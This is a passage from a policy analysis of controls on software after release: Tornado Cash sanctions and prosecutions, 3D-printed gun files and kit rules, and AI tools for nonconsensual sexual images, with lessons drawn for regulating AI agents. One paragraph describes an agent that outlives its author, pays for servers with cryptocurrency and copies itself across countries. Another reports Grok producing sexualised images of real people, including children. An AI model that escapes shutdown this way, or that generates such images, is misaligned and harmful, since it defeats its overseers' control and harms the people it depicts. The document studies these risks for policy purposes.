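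Tornado Cash makes money hard to trace by mixing many people's deposits. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a pool and keeps a secret key. Later, anyone with the key can withdraw the same amount to a new address. The program checks that the key matches one of the deposits without revealing which one. The amounts are fixed because an unusual sum, such as 37.2 ether, would be easy to recognise when withdrawn.

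The protection depends on other users. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal. If a thief made 600 of those deposits, the observer can guess that most of the withdrawals are the thief's.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a payment or a key. The developers could originally update them. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers permanently gave up control of at least 20 contracts, including the pools, in a 2020 procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Removing the pools would now require a change to Ethereum.

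Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed, including the website that made the pools easy to use and the register of "relayers", third parties who pay the network's fee for a withdrawal in return for a cut. Without a relayer, a user has to send ether to the new address first to cover the fee, which can reveal the link they wanted to hide. Part of most relayers' fees went to holders of the project's token, TORN, who had locked it in a contract for voting on the project's affairs.

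### The sanctions and the companies' response

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. OFAC was mainly concerned about the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea. The United States says North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for weapons.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) stated that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The three thefts it itemised total about $559 million, or 8% of that. The rest probably included other crimes but also a lot of lawful use. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixing services in 2022 was tied to laundering.

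The sanctions barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from transactions involving Tornado Cash. The project's main websites quickly went offline, and some large exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the USDC held at those addresses. It could do this because it controls USDC, whereas nobody can freeze ether.

GitHub removed the source code and suspended several developers' accounts. The pools were unaffected because they run from the blockchain. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon reposted the code for teaching. In September, OFAC explained that people could still interact with the open-source code as long as they didn't use it for prohibited transactions, and GitHub restored it. Like Anthropic when it shut off Fable 5 for everyone, GitHub had gone further than the government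 required, because the rules were unclear and mistakes could be expensive.

### A 72% fall in use

The best measurement comes from *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Because the blockchain is public, the researchers could count every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions announcement.

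| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72% and stayed low. The market value of TORN fell by about 60% within days. It had been rising until the day before the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the sanctions.

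The study had no comparison group of similar services that escaped sanctions, and cryptocurrency was already in a slump in 2022, so the sanctions may not have caused the whole fall. But the "before" average includes the service's early months, when fewer people used it, so the drop from its mid-2022 level may have been larger than 72%.

The figures also don't separate thieves from people with lawful reasons for privacy. The sanctions gave an American who wanted to hide a donation good reason to stop using Tornado Cash, but a North Korean hacker was already breaking the law. A launderer who kept laundering money through another mixer would also count towards the fall.

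Sanctions can hurt launderers indirectly, because each lawful user who leaves shrinks the crowd they hide in. The evidence on this is mixed. Far fewer new users made deposits after the sanctions, but the average amount of ether in three of the four pools was higher. It was lower in the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money and is the most convenient for laundering large thefts. People moving small amounts could still hide fairly well, but someone moving thousands of ether probably had less cover.

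### Nine refusals out of ten

Every Ethereum payment has to pass through a few companies before it becomes final. Builders assemble payments into blocks, and proposers choose which block to add to the ledger next. Twelve builders made about 79% of the blocks in the study, so the government had a small number of businesses to influence.

For the first year of the sanctions, many large builders kept including Tornado Cash payments. On 17 August 2023, a federal trial court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. Nearly all the remaining payments then relied on one company, Titan Builder, which had made about a tenth of all blocks since February.

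Tornado Cash payments could still go through when only one block in ten accepted them. Ethereum adds a block roughly every 12 seconds, so a launderer would wait about two minutes on average. If the remaining builders also refused, the payments might not go through at all. Brownworth and colleagues therefore call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile. It may be sturdier than they suggest, because anyone can become a builder and proposers can build their own blocks.

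The two largest proposers, who together added about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash payments throughout. They could easily have refused, because they knew which builders included these payments. Refusing would not have cost them money, since blocks with these payments earned 15% to 23% less in fees. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a New York Fed blog post about the study, concludes that the large proposers valued openness for its own sake. They may also have believed that the law didn't apply to them, and for some foreign companies that was probably true.

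The builders' change of course suggests that legal clarity matters a lot. OFAC had given companies only limited guidance on which activities were illegal, and many waited for a judge to decide. A government that wants cloud companies to refuse certain agents would probably get faster results by defining exactly what they must refuse.

### Why the appeals court ruled against the Treasury

Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, began using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address.

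The sanctions rested mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. On 26 November 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that the unalterable pools were not property. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, so even under the sanctions the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

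OFAC's own definition of property includes contracts and services, so the Treasury argued that the pools were contracts or services. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, while the pools have no one who can make an agreement. He also thought that a service involves human effort, so the pools were a tool for providing a service, not a service themselves.

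The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the government could sanction, and its ruling did not cover the contracts that developers could still change. The court acknowledged the danger of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law, but said that only Congress could fix this.

One result is an odd incentive for developers to give up control of their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that contracts may be open to sanctions if their developers can still upgrade them. A developer who can still repair a flaw or block a thief therefore carries more legal risk than one who has given up all control. The abandoned American rule on model weights had a similar fault, since developers could escape it by publishing the weights.

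OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The Treasury then argued that the delisting made the lawsuit moot, as *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) explains. A Texas judge still ruled in April that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for such software, says in *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* that the delisting did not cover Roman Semenov, one of the founders.

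### The cases against the developers

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, another founder, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges rejected his argument that the software ran by itself. They reasoned that it worked as he and his colleagues had designed it, with nothing to keep criminals out. Pertsev appealed.

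American prosecutors charged Semenov and the third founder, Roman Storm, in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Two years later, a New York jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed-business charge but could not agree on the other two, so prosecutors could seek a retrial on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

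The American case rested heavily on what the founders did after they gave up control of the pools. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) sanctioned Semenov personally, alleging that he kept helping to run the service despite evidence that North Korea was using it. The founders had added a check for sanctioned addresses to the website, but allegedly knew it would be easy to evade. The check did not affect people who sent instructions straight to the pools.

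The legal case is simpler when a mixer has an ordinary operator. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. It found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. The main difficulty in that case was proving who ran the mixer.

American policy on developers shifted soon after Storm's trial. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then led the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges like the one Storm was convicted of where software is truly decentralised and only users control their money. A later administration could reverse that policy. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, a bill two House members reintroduced in 2025, proposed a firmer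 rule that developers who never control customers' money would not count as money transmitters.

Neither change would help most developers of agent software, because both concern the law on moving money. Storm's conviction has limited relevance to them for the same reason. The jury agreed only on a charge specific to payment businesses, and publishing an agent framework generally doesn't require a licence.

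### Three kinds of agent author

Suppose a programmer publishes a playbook for testing the security of company networks and then stops working on it. A year later, a gang uses it to break into a hospital. In American law, helping with a crime generally means intending it to succeed, and the programmer knew nothing about the attack. Prosecuting her would be difficult even without a free-speech defence, and it would not remove the playbook. The Dutch judgment is more worrying for her because it put so much weight on design. But Pertsev had worked on a running service for years, so his case gives little indication of how a court would treat someone who stopped work once the tool was published.

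Suppose someone writes attack playbooks, sells access to them on a website, updates them every week and answers customers' questions. If customers tell him which companies they are attacking and he keeps helping, prosecutors have evidence of knowledge and intent. Stopping him also ends the updates and advice, even though old copies remain. Tornado Cash's website and relayers resembled this business more than its pools did.

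A registry such as ClawHub falls between the two, because its operator has a continuing role but may not know which files are malicious. A duty to act on credible reports would fit that position better than criminal liability for every upload.

The third case is an agent that keeps running after its author has gone, perhaps paying for a rented server from a cryptocurrency account. It would be much easier to stop than Tornado Cash. The pools do so little computing that thousands of machines can run them as a routine part of keeping the ledger, but Ethereum could not run a large language model, which needs far more computing than a block allows. The agent therefore has to run on particular machines, which their owners can switch off. If it has copied itself to servers in several countries, each owner would have to switch off their own.

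The ruling on property may also matter less for agents, because a published framework or model usually has a copyright owner, and Willett counts copyrights as property. So a government could probably block dealings in a sanctioned developer's copyright, though this would not disable copies people already have.

Tornado Cash's pools hid each user among the others, so they hid the remaining users less well when lawful users left. A copy of an agent such as OpenClaw works the same no matter how many other people stop using it. A ban that most people obeyed would therefore not weaken the copies that criminals keep.

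### Deterrence and its cost

Prosecutors can argue that authors are the right people to punish because the software can't be recalled. An author decides whether to add safeguards before release and whether to give up control. If authors expect to be held responsible for a careless choice, some will make a better one while they still can. Thieves are often anonymous or protected by a hostile government, but Storm lived in the United States and Pertsev in the Netherlands. The threat of prosecution also only has to reach the few people who can write a good mixer or a reliable attack playbook.

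Tornado Cash's pools kept working after both arrests. No one knows how well the arrests deterred other developers. The blockchain shows how many people used Tornado Cash, but no one can count the programs that developers decided not to write.

The objection to such prosecutions is that they punish people for publishing software that strangers later misuse. Nearly every security tool helps some criminals, and authors generally know this. If that general knowledge were enough for a conviction, publishing Sliver, the free alternative to Cobalt Strike, would be a crime, and security testers would lose the tool too. The threat also falls mainly on people who publish under their own names. Steinberger released OpenClaw under his name and could be asked to fix it, while the people who uploaded password-stealing skills to ClawHub mostly hid who they were. Harsh liability could persuade a developer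 like him to publish anonymously and disappear, leaving nobody to fix the software.

A narrower rule would answer much of this objection. It could punish people who publish a tool intending to help with crimes, or who keep serving customers they know to be criminals, and leave alone those who only publish. Even then, the line is hard to draw. Storm did far more than publish, yet after a trial of several weeks the jury could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money.

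## Printed-gun files: controls on publication, printers and possession

People had used Tornado Cash for years before it was sanctioned, but American officials demanded the removal of files for 3D-printed guns three days after the first release. They later kept export controls on files that anyone could still download. Those controls are probably the closest precedent for controlling AI models or playbooks after publication, but they seem to have done little to stop the files from circulating. The clearest falls in homemade guns came after governments restricted the physical kits of parts that buyers assembled at home.

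### From the Liberator to the Commerce Department

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May the State Department demanded that Wilson remove them, along with files for nine other gun parts. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department considered the files technical data about munitions and their publication a breach of the export rules that had once covered encryption.

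Wilson complied, but told Popular Science (2013), "I mean, we win." By Defense Distributed's own count, people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies were also on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

He was right that the government couldn't recall the files, but download counts are a poor measure of how many people made guns. Seven years later, 20 American cities recovered only 32 printed guns at crime scenes in a year, according to WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*.

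Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the demand violated its freedom of speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the company publish the files. A group of states then sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission. New Jersey had also threatened legal action. The company took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards until November, according to Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

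In January 2020, the government issued rules moving export control of most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Another lawsuit by states kept the printed-gun files under State Department control until 26 May 2021.

### An export rule for files already online

The move would normally have ended control of the files, because the regulations exclude material that is already published. The department therefore wrote an exception, which was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Under the exception, a file on the internet is still controlled if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to produce a complete firearm, or the frame or receiver that American law treats as the gun itself.

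BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) interprets this broadly to include design files that ordinary software can convert for the machine with little or no extra work. But the exception applies only to files on the internet, so a printed book of the same code would apparently avoid export controls, as the book of PGP's code once did.

Suppose a student in Ohio finds a covered file on a foreign website and reposts it on her blog. She needs a licence from BIS, no matter how many people have already downloaded the file, and BIS's policy is to refuse one. A licence given to someone else would not cover her. She risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. She could avoid the rule by confirming that no one outside the United States and Canada, and no other foreign national, could download the file, but a tick-box for visitors would not be enough. Because the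 rule concerns exports, it doesn't stop her from keeping the file or printing a gun at home.

In the same document, however, BIS relaxed controls on the technology for making bayonets because that technology is widely known and licences were unlikely to limit its spread. The same reasoning could apply to a gun file with 100,000 downloads. BIS could reply that a ready-to-print file supplies much of the skill that a bayonet maker still needs.

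There appears to be no public case of BIS punishing anyone for posting a gun file under this rule. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, calls the exception inadequate. The rule may still have influenced Defense Distributed, the best-known publisher, which put its files back online in 2020 but now screens visitors and turns away those outside the United States. A company with a public name and address has far more reason to obey than someone posting anonymously on a foreign website.

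The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for AI, requiring a licence to post the weights of sufficiently dangerous models even if copies were already online. It would probably have the same limits, doing little about Chinese laboratories or people who already had copies.

The scope of the exception would also be harder to define. Officials can work out what a gun file makes by examining it, but they would have to test what a model can do in order to classify it.

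### Functional code and free speech

New Jersey passed its own law in November 2018, making it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against them.

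Judge Krause, writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover code that is purely functional. To tell which is which, a court should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. This gives code less protection than *Junger*, an encryption case in which another appeals court compared source code to sheet music. Krause objected to that comparison because code can make a machine act, while a musical score has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as tools even though they convey information.

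The court left open whether gun files are protected speech. It found that Defense Distributed had not explained what each file did or expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, because the court accepted that some code counts as protected speech.

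Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when it shows further signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and it filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

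If the Third Circuit's approach survives, a state could probably restrict model weights more easily than playbooks, though it could try to justify restricting a playbook by comparing it to an aeronautical chart.

The judges also found New Jersey's law clear enough to enforce, partly because it covers only digital models that can program a printer to make a gun. A ban on attack playbooks would be hard to write that narrowly.

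### Bans on possession

A ban on distribution does not affect copies people already have. In early 2026 New Jersey also made it a crime for an unlicensed person to possess the printing instructions, according to Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch*. Washington banned both printing guns and distributing the files, and Colorado banned printing by anyone except licensed manufacturers and dealers. Maine and Virginia passed laws against guns without serial numbers, and these laws apply no matter how the gun was made.

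Police can rarely detect a file on a private computer, so a law against possessing gun files will probably be most useful for adding a charge after a search for something else. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the federal firearms agency ATF, describes a 2021 search of a Wisconsin home where officers found 3D printers, guns, gun parts and memory cards holding gun designs. The owner was a convicted felon whom investigators suspected of trading guns for methamphetamine. He received 46 months in prison for illegally possessing firearms, so prosecutors did not need a law about the files.

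### The federal rule on kits

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) estimates from a national survey that American adults owned about 10.1 million privately made firearms in December 2024. About two thirds of these guns came from kits or unfinished parts, and only 16% came from 3D printers.

Many kits took less than half an hour to assemble and required no more skill than store-bought furniture, according to The Trace (2024). They appealed mainly because buyers could avoid a background check and a serial number. Police call untraceable homemade weapons "ghost guns".

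A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 treated many of these kits as firearms. Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that sellers must have a licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and ensure the guns have serial numbers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in March 2025. The rule may still not cover kits that need special tools or more expertise. Polymer80, once the largest manufacturer of kits, had shut down by the end of 2024.

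### Did homemade guns become less common?

ATF publishes the number of privately made firearms that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The last column compares that number with the total for all crime guns in ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

| Year | Privately made firearms | As a share of all traced crime guns |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 0.7% |
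| 2019 | 5,926 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5.3% |

These counts cover printed guns, guns made from kits, and small devices that convert a gun to automatic fire. Fortune (2026) notes that the report doesn't give a separate figure for printed guns. Part of the rise reflects police learning to recognise homemade guns, and ATF thinks police recovered many more that they never submitted. In California, some of the growth may reflect enforcement of a 2019 registration law, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*.

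The rise nearly stopped in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule. ATF counted 2,924 conversion devices in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Excluding them, the total fell by about 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. This calculation is rough because another ATF table lists fewer conversion devices.

Local figures also show a decline. Baltimore police recovered more than 500 ghost guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to Good Morning America. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% over the same two years in the cities it studied. But state laws and lawsuits against kit sellers came at about the same time as the federal rule, and overall recoveries of crime guns were also falling, so these figures don't show how much of the decline the rule caused.

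The survey by Fletcher and colleagues comes closer to testing the rule. Among owners who had acquired their latest homemade gun in the previous two years, 67% had undergone a background check for it, compared with 45% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The rule should produce such an increase, but the comparison includes only 40 recent buyers and 91 earlier ones, and the researchers say their sample was too small to measure the rule's effect directly. People who plan to use a gun in a crime are also unlikely to describe it in a survey.

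Some buyers may have switched from kits to printers. Police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. That increase of 293 looks too small so far to cancel out the fall in kit guns, since Baltimore alone recovered at least 190 fewer ghost guns in 2024 than in 2022. But police may miss some printed guns, and people who can't get a kit may buy an ordinary gun illegally.

### Making printers refuse

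Printed guns drew much more attention after December 2024, when a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare with what police said was probably a 3D-printed gun. Some states have since turned to regulating the printers. 3D Printing Industry attributes this shift to how easily people can copy, modify and redistribute design files.

New York's governor signed a law on 27 May 2026 that requires 3D printers sold in the state to include software that blocks the printing of gun parts. California followed in September with AB 2047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), manufacturers must attest that their printers have the blocking technology, and the state justice department will list the printers that qualify. The ban on selling other printers starts in 2029, and the law makes it a crime to knowingly disable the blocking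 for certain purposes, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

It is too early to know how well either law will work. The software has to recognise altered gun designs without rejecting harmless parts of a similar shape. Existing printers will remain in use, and a determined buyer can look for a printer in another state.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* that nearly all gun violence involves commercial firearms and that the law will let manufacturers lock in customers and collect their data. The small number of printed guns supports the first point for now. But recoveries of all privately made firearms grew 17-fold in six years, so a state that waits for printed guns to become common may find millions of unrestricted printers already in people's homes.

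### What could work for AI agents

| Measure | What it depends on | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on posted files | A publisher the government can identify | The same control on weights, and perhaps on some playbooks |
| Ban on possessing files | A search that finds the file | The same ban, with exemptions for security testers |
| Background checks for kits | A seller who delivers parts to each buyer | Identity checks for customers of hosted models or rented hardware |
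| Blocking in printers | A machine that makes recognisable objects | Screening by a company that hosts the model |

The controls on files transfer most directly to AI, but there is little evidence that they reduced the number of printed guns. The kit rule has better evidence behind it, but it depends on a physical object. Each kit gun needs its own parts, so sellers have repeated chances to check a buyer, whereas someone who has downloaded an agent framework can copy it without contacting anyone again. Police can also seize a gun, but seizing one copy of an agent leaves the others working.

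Printer blocking would be hard to replicate on a computer chip. A printer can compare a shape with known gun parts before printing it, but a chip performs much the same arithmetic whether an agent is reading an invoice or forging one. A company that hosts the model can see the requests, so it has a better chance of telling the two apart.

A closer equivalent of the kit rule would be to require cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents enough hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Like kit sellers, cloud companies supply something physical that users can't download. The check would miss people who use their own hardware.

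## AI tools for making sexual images without consent

Printed guns are still uncommon, so a state can regulate printers before most of the possible harm occurs. AI tools for making sexual images were already widespread when the United States passed its first federal law against publishing such images in 2025. Developers had begun releasing capable open image models in 2022, and users had built tens of thousands of files that let the models produce likenesses of real people. Since the law passed, governments and companies have closed some websites and made the tools harder to find and pay for, but they have done little about people who already have the files.

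### From an open model to a paid website

An open image model turns a written description into a picture on the user's own computer. A general model often produces a poor likeness of a particular person, so users add a small file, trained on photographs of that person, that adjusts the model's output. Anyone with the model and the add-on file can make any number of pictures of that person.

People share add-on files for making these images on model-sharing sites, which also host plenty of harmless material. Someone without technical skill can instead use an "undressing" website or app, whose operator runs the model and needs only a photograph. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites prices as low as six cents an image.

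These businesses depend on other companies. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and describes promoters advertising such services on ordinary discussion sites. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 undressing websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Payment companies collect the money. A regulator can contact all of these suppliers, even if the website's owner is anonymous.

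### Counting the likeness files

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best measure of the open tools. It covers every model on one large sharing site that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, about 80% of them add-on files, and users had downloaded them a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 models, and almost 2,400 new ones appeared in December 2024.

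The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image models from two sites, using the variants' names and descriptions to find out whom they depicted. Of the 2,083 that imitated identifiable people, 96% depicted women. Some of the people imitated on the first site were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Nobody knows how many sexual images people made with these files. The researchers generated none, for ethical reasons, and someone who downloads a file might make no images with it or thousands. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. The count also leaves out files that people trade privately.

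Cui and colleagues instead studied finished images. They identified 24,105 sexual images and videos on an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026, and 56% depicted people who were not public figures. Earlier studies had put that share at about 5%, but a major site in that research accepted only images of celebrities, while this forum's users could request images of anyone, including people they knew. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the change.

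### Payment companies change a site's rules

The site that Hawkins and colleagues studied restricted models of real people mainly because of its payment companies. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped paying for content that used real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find, according to the technology news site 404 Media. It still lost its card processor, and card payments stopped on 23 May. That month the site banned all models of real people, citing both payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, 404 Media reported.

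Payment companies can act this fast because they don't have to prove that any particular file is illegal, and a site that sells memberships can't go long without card payments. But not needing proof makes them poor regulators. The April rules also covered fetish images of invented people, which are lawful in many countries, and a site that loses its processor can't appeal to a court as it could against a government order.

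The site gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and volunteers used the time to copy them. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another large host. Many uploaders moved to a rival site, which announced its own restrictions that summer, again under pressure from payment processors.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models on eight hosts, found similar copying. The models' developers had advertised them for uses the hosts restrict. The day after the April rule change, many models from the first site appeared on an archive with no published content policy. About 12% of the study's 23,947 models remained available through the archive after their original hosts banned them. In the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, nearly all the links to sexual models led to a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of those models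 at least once, but anyone could still download them.

Some evidence suggests that likeness models became harder to find by browsing. Wang and colleagues identified 935 models of real people across all eight hosts by May 2026, compared with the 34,439 that the Oxford researchers had found on one. Much of that difference comes from method, because Wang and colleagues searched for a fixed list of words such as "nudify" and could have missed a file labelled only with a person's name.

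The archive also depended on ordinary companies. One mainstream host stored 3,820 of the files the archive linked to, and just 424 accounts had uploaded them. By investigating those accounts, the host could remove much of the collection, though someone could upload it again.

### Lawsuits against the websites

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reported that he relied partly on California's unfair competition law and that his office had not yet identified many of the owners. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

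The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that ten sites had shut down by June 2025, and that one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and never again operate a website that makes such images. In an interview for Indicator's *San Francisco’s city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said that 11 of the original sites had closed, "at least in California". Two defendants had settled, and he expected to win default judgments against at least three others. Default judgments can be hard to enforce when the operator never came to court.

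It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits reduced total use. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted 20.7 million visits in May 2025 across 31 sites offering such tools. The lists of sites differ, so these figures can't establish a decline, but they show that a large market remained nine months after Chiu sued.

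In June 2025 Meta sued to stop a Hong Kong company from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram, after the company had repeatedly got around Meta's ad checks. Service providers can act more quickly than courts. MrDeepfakes, a fake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation,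 according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

A deadline gives victims a fixed time by which platforms must act, which they often lacked before. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research that found platforms' reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective. The FTC wrote to at least 15 companies before the duty began and sent warnings to a dozen the day after, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the act. These are signs of active enforcement, but they don't show how many images platforms removed.

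The act requires platforms only to make "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and Orrick notes that the meaning of that phrase is unclear. A cropped picture may no longer count as identical. The short deadline could also lead a cautious platform to remove lawful images without checking the complaint properly.

Medeiros and colleagues point out that American law targets the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not those who supply the models, add-on files and tutorials. Some forum users wrote that they had moved to encrypted groups because they believed the law didn't cover sharing there.

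### Did posting move to other sites?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether deepfake pornography withstood two events in 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and the site MrDeepfakes closed about a week later. The study tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

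For each site, they used a method called a synthetic control to estimate how many fake images people would have posted if neither event had happened. They built a weighted combination of the site's other pornographic sections that closely followed posting in the fake-image section before 28 April. Any gap between the combination and actual posting after that date would be their estimate of the two events' joint effect.

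An anonymous forum's request section received about 3,294 more posts a week than the estimate, a second site's section for fakes received 737 more, and a third site's "AI-generated" category received 103 more. Two related categories on the third site showed no clear change.

The study is good evidence that posting did not collapse, but weaker evidence that users moved because of the law or the closure. The rise on the second site began in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving, which could increase AI-made pornography relative to other kinds without any change in the law. The data end more than seven months before the 48-hour duty began, so the study can't show whether that duty works.

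Medeiros and colleagues found that forum users mentioned models and other resources more often in July and August 2025, after the large sharing site banned likeness models. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with activity before it.

### The Grok episode

The largest known surge of such images came from a hosted service, xAI's chatbot Grok. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

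That is about 270,000 images a day, compared with roughly 590 a day in the forum. The figures aren't equivalent, because "sexualised" can include a picture of someone in a bikini and the forum count includes only images that people posted. Even so, a gap that large suggests putting a tool in front of millions of people can matter more than whether its files are public.

The company could also change the tool for everyone at once. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had already begun investigating X. Medeiros and colleagues count the episode among the incidents that shaped recent legislation, including the EU's.

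### Banning the tools themselves

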